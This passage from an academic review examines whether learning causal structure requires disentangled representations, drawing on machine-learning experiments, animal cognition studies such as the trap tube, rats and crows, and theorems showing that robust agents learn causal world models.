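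This criticism weakens the evidence of failure in the light tunnel only slightly. The factors there were correlated, which can inflate MCC, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the contrastive method's low score of 0.29 on real pictures. Its 0.89 on simulated pictures is more doubtful. In general, when the set of codes is small, a low MCC is better evidence of failure than a high MCC is of success.

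### Settling for blocks

One response to such difficulties is to aim only for block-level recovery, as Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues do in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026). Their block consists of every factor that at least one available intervention affects. Each intervention may affect several factors, and the agent does not need to know which ones.

Two conditions replace the usual requirement of clean interventions on single factors. The first is that every direct cause of a factor in the block must also be in the block. In the example of the lamp on an adjustable table, the table's height is a cause of the lamp's height. An agent that only hung the lamp from the ceiling would not meet this condition, because none of its interventions would affect the table. It would meet the condition if it also cranked the table up or down.

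The second condition requires the interventions to be varied enough. For each intervention, the agent compares the gradient of the log density with the gradient under ordinary conditions. The difference can point only along the affected factors and their direct causes. Across the interventions, these differences must span as many independent directions as the block has factors. A robot whose pushes always change both the position and the orientation of a cup could meet this condition with two sufficiently different kinds of push.

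Acartürk and colleagues also applied the idea to a simulated robot, trying to recover its pose from unlabelled images and video. This breaks further assumptions, since successive frames depend on one another and the number of factors is unknown. They report that the codes retained significant information about the block. This is weaker than their theorem's guarantee, under which the block's codes also contain no information about other factors. Because the robot was simulated, the result also leaves open how well the method would work with a real camera.

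### Reasoning puzzles

If the factors are so hard to recover, it matters how much an agent gains by recovering them. In 2019, van Steenkiste and colleagues tested networks on puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of pictures. They found that networks solved the puzzles better when they worked from more disentangled codes, and the advantage was greatest when they had seen few examples. Others then recommended disentangled codes for reasoning tasks.

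In 2024, Nai, Wen and colleagues repeated the test with a wider range of models in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*. Each puzzle shows eight of the nine pictures in a three-by-three grid and six candidates for the ninth. The rows follow rules about factors such as shape and colour, so a solver must use those factors. Nai and colleagues first trained 720 encoders without labels. Half were variational autoencoders designed for disentanglement, such as the β-VAE. The other half used BYOL, a general-purpose method that trains a network to give similar codes to altered versions of the same picture and does nothing to encourage disentanglement. They then froze each encoder and trained ten networks to solve puzzles from its codes, 7,200 in all. Half of these solvers were transformers and half were WReNs, an older design for this kind of puzzle.

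The best encoders of each kind gave these results, where guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time:

| Pictures | Solver | Accuracy with autoencoder | Accuracy with BYOL | Disentanglement of autoencoder | Disentanglement of BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | WReN | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 3D shapes | Transformer | 87.0% | 88.0% | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Flat shapes | WReN | 68.7% | 72.2% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
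| Flat shapes | Transformer | 66.4% | 78.1% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

BYOL was slightly or clearly better in every row, with much less disentangled codes. It did not need noticeably more examples either.

The best predictor of success was informativeness, which Nai and colleagues measured by how accurately a linear classifier could read the factors from the codes. Among the autoencoders with WReN solvers on the 3D shapes, informativeness had a rank correlation of 0.86 with accuracy after 10,000 training steps, while the correlations for the six measures of disentanglement ranged from 0 to 0.57. Among the BYOL encoders, informativeness still predicted success, but most measures of disentanglement correlated negatively with it.

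Nai and colleagues can also explain the earlier finding. Among autoencoders, more disentangled codes tend to be more informative, so disentanglement looks useful even if the benefit comes from informativeness. When the researchers compared autoencoders of similar informativeness, the correlations between disentanglement and accuracy were between 0.09 and 0.28 after 1,000 steps and between −0.10 and 0.10 after 10,000. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so disentanglement gave a small advantage over about the first 32,000 puzzles and almost none by 320,000. This fits the view that disentanglement modestly helps learning from limited data, and counts against the view that reasoning about factors requires it.

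"Informative" has a stronger meaning here than in the definition of disentanglement, which only required the codes to determine the factors, however complicated the rule. The pixels of a picture also meet that requirement. In these experiments, codes were useful when a simple rule could extract the factors from them. This is possible even with entangled codes, such as the sum and difference of two switches.

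### New combinations of familiar factors

Separate codes should help most with combinations of factors the agent has not seen, but the puzzle experiments did not withhold particular combinations. For example, an agent that has seen red rubber balls and blue wooden ones, and represents colour and material separately, seems well prepared for a blue rubber ball.

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, show that a network given separate factors can still fail on new combinations of them. Their network received the horizontal position x and the vertical position y of a blurry dot as separate inputs and had to draw the dot. The training pictures covered every value of x and every value of y, but none had a dot in a square region in the middle. When given a position in that region, the network usually drew several dots elsewhere.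 It had apparently stored the training pictures and was overlaying those that shared the given x with those that shared the given y.

The separation was perfect at the input and deteriorated inside the network. Liang and colleagues measured this by changing x slightly, then y slightly, and comparing the two resulting changes in the activity of a layer:

factorisation = 1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy)

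Here g_xx and g_yy are the squared lengths of the two changes, and g_xy is their dot product. The result is 1 if the changes are at right angles and 0.5 if they are identical. It fell gradually from layer to layer, so the later layers mixed what the first layer had kept separate.

Two remedies worked. One gave each value of x or y its own picture-sized grid of weights and used a penalty to keep those grids simple. The other changed only the training data, adding pictures of whole vertical and horizontal stripes, each showing a single coordinate. With stripes and a few dots, the network learned to draw dots in the missing region. For a picture N pixels wide, the number of training pictures it needed grew in proportion to N, compared with N³ for dots alone. Liang and colleagues stress that this is a toy problem, but it shows that disentangled inputs do not guarantee generalisation.

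*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024), a study of larger networks, suggests the opposite. Lepori and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, to judge whether two objects have the same shape and colour. The objects came in 16 shapes and 16 colours, but each shape appeared in only two colours during training. To measure disentanglement, they looked for a part of the network's activity that carried colour alone. They copied this part from one picture into another and checked whether the network's answer changed as it would if the object had changed colour. They did the same for shape. The more often these swaps worked, the better a model handled new pairings of shape and colour.

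That comparison covered only a few models, which also differed in how much data they had previously been trained on. A further experiment by Lepori and colleagues is more informative because it manipulated disentanglement directly. They trained networks from scratch, with or without a term that rewarded separate representations of shape and colour. They also tried a term that rewarded working first within each object and then between objects. In a harder task, the networks had to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, so any pair of matching objects went with any other matching pair. The table gives the accuracy on new combinations, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

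| Training rewards | Same or different objects | Same or different relations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 86.1% | 54.1% |
| Working in stages | 92.3% | 50.1% |
| Both | not reported | 77.4% |

Rewarding disentanglement clearly helped, but on the easier task working in stages helped more, perhaps partly because it also encourages a network to represent each object clearly. On the harder task, neither helped much alone. As with the dots, separate factors were useful only when the network then processed them in the right way.

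Lepori and colleagues also use "disentangled" more loosely than to mean one code per factor. Their reward assigned 384 coordinates to shape and the rest to colour, and the network could mix coordinates freely within each group. In the networks trained without this reward, the researchers had to rotate the coordinates before they could find the groups.

### Directions instead of codes

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what a representation must look like if generalisation to new combinations succeeds. They consider an encoder whose codes feed into linear classifiers, one for each factor. The classifiers learn from some of the combinations, and Uselis and colleagues require three things of them:

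1. For every combination of factor values, some set of codes would lead the classifiers to report it.
2. Classifiers trained on any permitted selection of combinations are right about all the others.
3. Classifiers trained on different permitted selections give the same probabilities.

Suppose there are k factors, each either on (1) or off (0), and that the classifiers train by gradient descent on a standard loss. The permitted selections are either all those with just over half of the combinations, or all those that contain one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single factor. The codes for a combination c must then be a sum of vectors, one for each factor,

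z(c) = u_1(c_1) + … + u_k(c_k)

and the directions of change for different factors must be at right angles:

(u_i(1) − u_i(0)) · (u_j(1) − u_j(0)) = 0 for every i ≠ j

The proof works because this kind of training converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. An example with two switches shows why the angle matters. A classifier has to tell whether the first switch is on, and it trains on every state except the one in which only that switch is on. One encoder outputs the sum and difference of the switches. Another outputs the skewed mixtures 3s_1 + 2s_2 and 2s_1 + 3s_2.

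| State | Sum and difference | Skewed mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Only second on | (1, −1) | (2, 3) |
| Both on | (2, 0) | (5, 5) |
| Only first on (not in training) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |

For the sum and difference, the widest-margin classifier labels the first switch as on if z_1 + z_2 is greater than 1. The total is 2 in the unseen state, so the classifier is right. For the skewed mixtures, it labels the first switch as on if 3z_1 + 2z_2 is greater than 18.5. This rule fits all three training states, but the unseen state gives only 13, so the classifier wrongly labels the first switch as off. Both encoders add up a vector for each switch and lose no information, but the directions of those vectors differ. Turning on the first or second switch moves the sum-and-difference code by (1, 1) or (1, −1), which are at right angles, and moves the skewed code by (3, 2)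 or (2, 3), which point in similar directions.

So the requirement concerns directions in the whole space of codes, not individual codes. A representation with one code per factor always meets it, because different codes are at right angles by construction, and so does any rotation of that representation. Ben's codes therefore meet it too, even though neither of them stands for size or brightness. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for the same setting, so Ben would generalise to new combinations there just as well as Anna.

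Real networks meet the requirement only in part. Uselis and colleagues examined widely used image encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn from captioned pictures, and the DINO family, which learns from pictures alone. Sums of vectors, one for each factor, explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in the relevant codes, compared with 12 to 42 per cent in a random baseline. The directions for different factors had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network, where 0 means a right angle. Classifiers trained on a tenth of the combinations were more accurate on unseen ones when the codes they used were closer to additive.

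The theorem assumes a fixed encoder and perfect agreement between classifiers, which no real system achieves, and the measurements are only correlations. But the linear classifiers help explain why the other experiments disagree. Liang and colleagues' network started from codes that fully met the requirement, since x and y had separate inputs. It failed because it had to draw a picture, which is not a linear function of the codes, and nothing in its training made its later layers treat x and y separately. A linear classifier has no later layers in which to mix the factors again. How much disentangled codes help depends on what the rest of the system does with them.

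### Learning causes from pixels

None of these experiments on reasoning or new combinations tests whether a system has learned what causes what. A network that recognises a blue rubber ball the first time it sees one may not have learned that rubber makes balls bounce, or what would happen if somebody replaced the rubber with wood. Generalisation of this kind could help with causal learning, but the two have to be tested separately.

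In 2021, Ke, Didolkar and colleagues ran an early direct test in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*. They built two small worlds in which an agent sees only pixels and its actions are interventions. In the "physics" world, the agent pushes blocks around a grid. A block can push a lighter one but not a heavier one, and the agent has to learn from the colours which blocks are heavier. In the "chemistry" world, the agent changes the colour of one block, and other blocks may then change colour according to a causal graph that the experimenters choose.

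Ke and colleagues trained four world models on 1,000 sequences of random actions. Two of them, an ordinary autoencoder and a variational one, represented the whole scene in a single vector. The other two kept a separate vector for each object. One of these, a graph neural network, treated all pairs of objects alike, while the other, a modular network, also learned which objects affect which. The researchers then tested how well the models predicted the effects of new actions, and whether an agent could use the models to reach a goal, such as a particular arrangement of blocks.

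Giving each object its own vector generally helped, especially when a goal was many steps away. The modular network did best in almost all the chemistry worlds, but even its ten-step prediction scores fell from over 90 to about 50 when the physics world grew from three objects to five. Long chains of causes were harder than graphs in which each action affects at most one other object. On those graphs, the ordinary autoencoder was among the best at prediction, so a model could learn simple causal relations without built-in separation of objects.

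In the physics world, most models predicted fairly well, yet with many of them an agent trying to reach a goal did only slightly better than one acting at random, particularly when there were more objects. An agent's causal knowledge is therefore hard to judge from prediction scores alone.

This comparison is evidence for modular architectures, and only indirectly for disentangled codes. Giving each block its own vector is closer to block-level recovery than to one code per factor, since the vector could still mix the block's colour and position. The architectures also differed in how they computed interactions, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from the separate vectors. A cleaner test would keep the learner the same and change only the codes, as Nai and colleagues did for puzzles.

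More recent research focuses on what an agent can learn once it has suitable codes. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder on labelled pictures so that each code corresponds to a known variable, such as the state of a particular domino. The agent first uses ordinary pictures to find which variables are directly linked, then intervenes to find the direction of each link. It also uses the interventions to correct the scale of its codes. If it sets a domino's tilt to 20 degrees and the code reads 17, it learns to adjust the reading.

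In one controlled experiment, Ding and colleagues gave the same system either interventions or an equal number of extra observations. The system recovered the true graph with 1,800 interventions, but with 1,800 extra observations it still could not tell the direction of six links. Choosing the interventions cleverly did not reduce the number needed compared with intervening on each variable in turn. The result confirms, in a system that works from pixels, that intervening can settle causal questions that observation leaves open.

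Across eight tasks with dominoes, gears, springs and robots, the system's graphs contained no errors in two tasks and four to nine in each of the others. CausalVAE, the 2020 system that also learns from labelled pictures, made more errors in every task. A third system, which learns from pairs of pictures taken before and after interventions, was more accurate in two tasks and less accurate in six. The systems did not all receive the same data, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiment with matched numbers. Ding and colleagues also use labels to specify what the codes mean, so their experiments cannot show whether an agent with entangled codes would have failed to learn the same graphs.

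## What do experiments on animals and people show?

Animals could help test whether causal learning needs separate factors, because they learn what their actions cause without anybody labelling their observations. Psychologists can watch what an animal does, but they can rarely see its internal representations. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, judge from behaviour how explicit an animal's causal understanding is. Torresan and Baltieri suggest that this explicitness is the degree to which the animal's representation is disentangled, which would link behaviour to representation.

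### Explicitness as disentanglement

Explicitness is one of three dimensions in a framework that builds on the work of the philosopher James Woodward. The other two are the sources of an animal's causal information (its own actions, the actions of others, or natural events) and how well it combines them. The framework lets researchers compare species without first agreeing on what counts as real causal understanding.

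An agent with an implicit model represents action and outcome as a single unit, as in "insert the stick, out comes the reward". An agent with an explicit model represents the intermediate causes separately from the action and the goal. Psychologists try to distinguish the two by how flexibly an animal uses what it has learned. Torresan and Baltieri imagine an animal that has learned to fetch a coconut from a pond with a rake. With a more explicit model, it might also use the rake to knock a coconut from a palm, or look for another long object when the rake is missing.

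A fused model leaves out information, such as the trap into which the reward might fall, whereas an entangled model can keep all the information but mix the factors. For example, the sum and difference of two switches preserve all the information about them, and an agent that can do the arithmetic could use them very flexibly. Separate codes for the stick, the food and the trap would not make an animal flexible if it did not know how these affect one another, which is the knowledge that strong disentanglement adds to weak disentanglement. Flexible behaviour is therefore evidence that an animal has the relevant information and some grasp of the mechanisms, but much weaker evidence that it has a separate code for each factor.

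### The trap tube

The trap tube is a transparent horizontal tube with food inside and a hole in the bottom that leads to a trap. The animal has to push the food out with a stick, and if it inserts the stick at the wrong end, the food falls into the trap. *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Visalberghi and Limongelli, 1994) describes a test of four monkeys that could already push food out of a plain tube. Each monkey had 140 trials, and three performed at chance. The fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95 per cent of its last 60 trials, but further tests showed that it was following a rule of inserting the stick at the end farther from the food. When the trap is in the middle, this rule works even if the animal ignores the trap.

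Chimpanzees did somewhat better. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) tested five chimpanzees. Two learned the task and chose the correct end before they started pushing. The researchers then moved the trap to one side and put the food in the middle of the tube, equally far from both ends. The two chimpanzees still succeeded, so they were not using Rb's rule. But the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* points out that they could have used another simple rule, such as always pushing the food away from the trap.

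That rule needs only one code, z = r − t, where r is the position of the food and t is the position of the trap, both in centimetres from the left end. If z is negative, the stick should go in at the right end, and if z is positive, at the left. With the food at 20 and the trap at 30, z is −10, so the stick should go in at the right. With the food at 30 and the trap at 10, z is 20, so it should go in at the left. This code mixes the two positions, and neither can be recovered from it, since many pairs of positions give the same z. Yet an animal that had only this code would pass both of the chimpanzees' tests.

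Another control turns the tube upside down, so that the trap sits harmlessly on top. An animal that understands the trap should then stop avoiding it. According to Völter and Call (2014), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Flexible Tool Use in Great Apes*, Rb took no account of whether the trap worked, and chimpanzees in a later study also tended to avoid the harmless trap. However, either end of an inverted tube works, so an animal that keeps avoiding the trap out of habit still gets the food. Silva, Page and Silva, in *Methodological–conceptual problems in the study of chimpanzees' folk physics*, gave trap-tube problems to adult humans, who presumably understood the trap but also showed an unnecessary bias towards the far end.

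Passing the control would not prove much about how an animal encodes these factors either. Suppose an animal's only code were u(r − t), where u is 1 when the tube is upright and 0 when it is inverted. The animal would avoid a working trap and have no preference when the trap was harmless, even though its code mixes three factors.

The success rate also depends heavily on what the animal has to do with its hands. Völter and Call review these results:

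| Task | Animals | Learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Push the food with a stick (1994) | Capuchins | 1 of 4 |
| Push the food with a stick (1995) | Chimpanzees | 2 of 5 |
| Push the food with a stick (2000) | Chimpanzees | 3 of 7 |
| Push or rake the food with a stick (2006) | Apes of several species | 3 of 8 |
| Move the food without a tool (2009) | Chimpanzees | 8 of 8 |

Mulcahy and Call's *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task* describes the three apes that succeeded by raking. They needed only 24 to 60 trials, and they did not avoid the inverted trap. *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, by Seed, Call and colleagues, describes the task without a tool. All eight chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap, but only one transferred the solution to two tasks that shared no visual cues with it. Because explicitness is about transfer, the other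 seven would score low on it even though they solved the problem.

Völter and Call then tested 21 apes with a maze in which food had to pass several traps on its way down. Apes that moved the food with their fingers did better than those that used a stick. The stick users failed to learn to avoid the traps, and did about as well as apes that could not see how the traps worked and had only coloured markers to guide them. Völter and Call suggest that watching the stick and the food at once overloads an ape's attention. Apes that had already learned to avoid the traps could still avoid them when using the stick. So an animal might have separate codes for every relevant factor and still fail because of the task's other demands.

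### Rats that make their own tone

A rat does not need to handle a tool to show whether it distinguishes seeing from doing, as Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) proposed in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*. The details are in *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006). On each of six days, the rats had four trials in which a tone followed a light, four in which sugar solution followed the light, and four in which a noise and sugar solution came together. A rat might therefore learn that the light causes both the tone and the food. (Some rats had a clicking sound instead of the light, and the tone and the noise swapped roles for some.)

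Next, the researchers put a lever in the cage. For some rats, each press produced the tone. A partner in the neighbouring cage heard the tone at the same moments, whatever it did. If the tone comes unprompted, the light may have caused it, and food may be on its way. A rat that produced the tone by pressing the lever doesn't have this reason to expect food. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, compare this to pressing one's own doorbell, when the chime no longer signals a visitor. In the notation for interventions, P(food | tone) is high, but P(food | do(tone)) is no higher than usual.

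The rats behaved as this reasoning predicts. Those that produced the tone put their noses into the feeder less often than those that only heard it. Producing the noise, which had accompanied food, made no such difference. Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that the associative theories of the time could not explain this. The statistical evidence was not very strong. The analysis included 23 of the 32 rats, because the researchers excluded five for poor learning and lost data from four when equipment failed. The test of whether the lever mattered more for the tone than for the noise gave a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold.

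A second experiment compared this training with a causal chain, in which the tone came before the light and the light before the food. A rat that produces the tone should still expect food after chain training. Pressing the lever reduced searching between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone in rats with common-cause training, but not in rats with chain training. However, among rats that produced the tone, those with chain training searched no more than those with common-cause training, so the difference in the lever's effect came from the rats that only heard the tone.

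Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed a much simpler explanation, that a rat busy with the lever has less time for the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that rats searched normally after producing the noise, and that rats pressed the lever about as often in total whether they produced the tone (21 presses on average) or heard it (19). But totals do not show what a rat was doing while the tone was on. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, report that when Dwyer's team recorded this, searching was low in the conditions where lever pressing was high. The team also failed to reproduce the crucial finding that the effect depends on common-cause training. As evidence on the other side, Dwyer and Burgess mention a follow-up by the original group, Leising, Wong and colleagues' *The special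 status of actions in causal reasoning in rats*.

Other critics raised stronger objections. *Classical conditioning mechanisms can differentiate between seeing and doing in rats* (Kutlu and Schmajuk, 2012) showed that an existing associative model reproduces the original results. The model also predicted that, with few test trials, pressing the lever would reduce searching after every kind of training, and data from both research groups confirmed this. In *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats* (Burgess, Dwyer and Honey, 2012), rats first learned that the lever was a possible cause of the tone. This should have made them readier to discount a tone they had produced, but the effect of the lever disappeared.

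Bowers and Timberlake did reproduce the main effect with 20 rats, measuring behaviour in two-second steps. The rats whose lever produced the tone searched the feeder unusually often just before pressing it. Neither the causal reasoning explanation nor the response competition explanation predicts this. Bowers and Timberlake explain it as part of a feeding sequence, in which a hungry rat explores the feeder, then seizes the lever as it would seize prey. The rats whose lever did nothing showed a similar pattern around their presses.

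Bowers and Timberlake also found a problem in the causal reasoning itself. In the causal model the rats supposedly learned, the tone is evidence of food only because it is evidence of the light. A rat that can see that the light is off should learn nothing about food from the tone, whether or not the rat produced it. The rat should distinguish the two cases only if it treats the state of the light as unknown or assumes some unseen cause of both the tone and the food. The first condition is more plausible in the later experiments, where Blaisdell and colleagues had removed the bulb.

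On balance, this evidence weighs against treating the lever experiment as proof of causal reasoning, but it does not rule such reasoning out. Dwyer and Burgess accept that response competition could occur in an animal that reasons causally. They prefer the simpler, associative account because of Morgan's Canon, the rule against assuming a higher mental faculty where a lower one would explain the behavior. They admit that "simpler" is hard to define here, since the associative model combines several mechanisms and takes extensive simulation to work out.

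Even a clear success would have done little to test the disentanglement hypothesis, because the experimenter had already mostly separated the events for the rats. A light, a tone and a taste of sugar reach a rat through different senses, and the experimenter chose when each occurred. The rats still had to learn how these events were related.

### Crows and hidden pipes

The relevant factors are less obvious in water tasks. In one, food floats out of reach in a tube of water, and a crow can raise it by dropping in stones. Jelbert and colleagues (2014) tested New Caledonian crows on several versions of this task in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*. According to Torresan and Baltieri's summary, the crows solved the task and seemed to attend to relevant factors, such as that large, solid objects displace more water than small or hollow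 ones.

A crow could learn which objects are worth dropping without encoding their volume, because each useful object brings the food visibly closer and so gives immediate feedback. Torresan and Baltieri also cite Hennefield and colleagues' critical meta-analysis of the crow experiments.

The crows failed when they could not see how the stones raised the food. Three tubes stood in a row, with the food in the middle one, which was too narrow for stones. A hidden U-shaped pipe joined it to one of its neighbours, so dropping stones into that neighbour raised the food. All the birds that Jelbert and colleagues tested chose between the outer tubes at random.

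The crows' result is also hard to explain by association alone. Dropping a stone into the joined tube still made the food rise, so a bird that learned only from feedback should have come to prefer that tube, given enough trials. Perhaps the crows expected a stone to affect only the water it falls into, and this causal knowledge misled them here. The result therefore may not mean that they had only an implicit model.

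The failure also reveals little about disentanglement. Unless the joined tube is marked, a board with the pipe on the left looks the same as one with the pipe on the right, just as two boxes that differ only in weight look the same. To find the pipe, the crow would have to drop a stone, watch the water and remember what happened.

### What people choose to control

Researchers can ask people directly to change one factor. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) describes two studies of how children and adults choose among machines with different effects. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action determines the outcome. If a machine has four buttons and each reliably produces a different size, the choice of button determines which of four outcomes occurs, which is two bits of information. A machine gives zero bits if it produces sizes at random, whichever button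 is pressed, or if it always produces the same size. Empowerment therefore requires outcomes that vary and that the agent can control.

When they had a goal, both children and adults preferred the machine whose effects were variable and controllable. When they were choosing what to play with, both groups shifted towards the machine whose effects were random, so control was not all they cared about. When participants had to choose a machine to "make things bigger", 73 per cent of the children and 80 per cent of the adults picked the one that changed size.

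This resembles the idea of independently controllable factors, in which an agent learns to separate the factors that its actions can change separately. But the participants did not have to discover size, because they could already see it and had a word for it. The instruction also specified which factor mattered, much as labels do for a neural network. Participants could also have chosen the right machine by remembering that it had made things bigger before, which is ordinary learning from the consequences of actions.

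According to the study, a causal model gives people more control, and seeking control in turn reveals more causal structure. If this is right, people can start to learn causes before they have a complete set of factors. The choices people made fit this account, but they do not show how anyone's representation changed as they learned.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the codes

Povinelli (2020), in *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?*, argues that researchers looking for higher-order thinking in animals are stuck on conceptual problems that they mostly fail to acknowledge. These problems arise partly because higher-order thoughts depend on simpler, perceptual representations of objects and events, which makes it hard to tell from behaviour what the higher-order thoughts contribute.

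Two animals can behave identically even if only one of them has disentangled codes. Suppose the first animal turns an observation x into codes z = f(x) and then takes the action π(z). The second has the codes z′ = R(z), where R mixes the first animal's codes without losing information, and takes the action π(R⁻¹(z′)). Since R⁻¹(z′) = z, the two animals do the same thing in every situation, including situations that neither has met before, so no version of the trap-tube test could show which of them has the disentangled codes.

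Behaviour during learning can be more informative, because a learning rule may work better with some codes than with others, as in the example of the skewed mixtures of two switches. A researcher who knew how an animal learns could therefore infer something about its codes from its mistakes in transfer tasks. But for a crow or a chimpanzee, the learning rule is as uncertain as the codes. Even if the rule were known, success would not show that the codes were disentangled, since some entangled codes, such as the sum and difference, can work just as well.

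### Giving artificial agents the same tasks

Torresan and Baltieri propose using machine-learning models to test hypotheses about how animals acquire causal knowledge, and offer their framework as the foundation for a research programme. The proposal is attractive because researchers can inspect an artificial agent's codes. To apply it to the trap tube, they would train artificial agents on raw images of a simulated version, give them the transfer tests that psychologists give to apes, and measure how disentangled their codes are. If explicitness is disentanglement, the agents that transfer best should have the most disentangled codes.

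Ke and colleagues' block-pushing worlds come close to this, but they include no trap tube or water task, and the study compared architectures, not codes. A good test would have to vary only the codes and rule out the explanation that Nai and colleagues found for visual puzzles, that disentangled codes merely tend to be more informative. Researchers could also alter the part of the network that seems to represent the trap and check whether the agent then acts as if the trap had moved.

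If agents with thoroughly entangled codes passed every test that apes pass, then passing those tests would not be evidence of disentanglement in apes, and the proposal that disentanglement is the same as explicitness would fail. If only agents with disentangled codes passed, the proposal would be much more plausible, but apes might still solve the tasks in a way that none of the networks had found. Researchers would have to measure the codes in apes' brains to find out.

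## Can an agent learn causal structure without disentangled codes?

An agent's behaviour can prove that it has learned what causes what, even though it doesn't reveal what the agent's codes look like. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed that any agent that chooses well across a large enough range of changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This holds for every kind of training and architecture, and the proof never mentions codes. The theorem is probably the best argument that an agent can learn causes without disentangling anything first, although it does not prove that this is possible.

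### Choices that reveal a causal model

The theorem is about an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that scores the outcome. Its environment consists of variables linked by a causal graph, and the variables include every common cause. The agent then has to choose well under new conditions without practising in them. Its regret is the best possible expected utility minus its own.

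Each shift is a local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone. It might fix a temperature at 20 degrees, raise it by 5 degrees, or turn every "on" into "off". Richens and Everitt chose these interventions because describing them doesn't require knowing the causal graph. The agent must also handle mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

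The result also assumes that the decision does not affect the variables that the utility depends on, and that no single policy is best under every distribution of the variables. Then, in almost all environments, the best decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility.

The garden path example makes it easy to check that choices carry this much information. Each morning, before looking outside, the gardener chooses between shoes and boots. Shoes score 1 on a dry path and 0 on a wet one, while boots score 0.6 on either. An observer knows these scores and sees which footwear the gardener picks, but never sees the rain or the path.

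Suppose somebody seeds the clouds so that it rains, and the path is then wet with a probability p that the observer does not know. The observer mixes this intervention with another, in which somebody dries the path. If the first happens with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, shoes score q(1 − p) + (1 − q) = 1 − pq on average. The gardener, who knows q, should switch from shoes to boots when this drops below 0.6, which happens at q = 0.4/p. A switch at q = 0.5 therefore reveals that p is 0.8. Two more mixtures give the rest of the model:

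| With probability q | Otherwise | Switch at | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes it rain | Somebody dries the path | q = 0.50 | P(wet given rain) = 0.4/0.50 = 0.8 |
| Somebody prevents rain | Somebody wets the path | q = 0.75 | P(wet given no rain) = 1 − 0.6/0.75 = 0.2 |
| Nobody intervenes | Somebody dries the path | q = 0.80 | P(wet) = 0.4/0.80 = 0.5 |

The overall probability of a wet path, 0.5, is halfway between 0.2 and 0.8, so it must rain on half of all nights. Making it rain changes the probability of a wet path, so the graph has an arrow from rain to wetness. It has no arrow back because it cannot contain loops. The general proof works in much the same way, starting with the variables that affect the utility directly and moving back through their causes.

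Records of rain and wet paths fit both directions of causation equally well, but a gardener's choices would reveal a wrong causal model. A gardener who thought wet paths cause rain would expect cloud seeding to leave the path unchanged, and would switch at q = 0.8 in the first mixture instead of 0.5. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to cope with such shifts includes a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data do not determine which of two variables causes the other, no architecture can guarantee good choices.

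Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If the gardener's choices can fall short of the best by up to 0.04, the first switch could come anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, and the observer learns only that p is between 0.73 and 0.89. For small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the recovered graph may lack weak arrows. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

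The theorem does not cover some finely tuned environments. For example, a variable might change how much the payoff fluctuates but never its average, so that no choice depends on it. The theorem also excludes variables with no influence on the utility, such as the colour of the garden gate.

### Long goals and models of transitions

The gardener's footwear has no effect on the path, but animals and robots mostly act to change something. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues instead asked what an agent must know to reach many goals in one unchanging environment.

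The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the policy of such an agent, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

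|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose pressing a button releases food with an unknown probability. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can reach in two ways: press ten times and get food at most r times, or press ten times and get food more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these. If it chooses "more than r" for every r up to 7 and "at most r" from 8 onwards, the median number of successes in ten presses is 8. The probability of food is therefore between about 0.74 and 0.84, and a goal with more presses would narrow this range.

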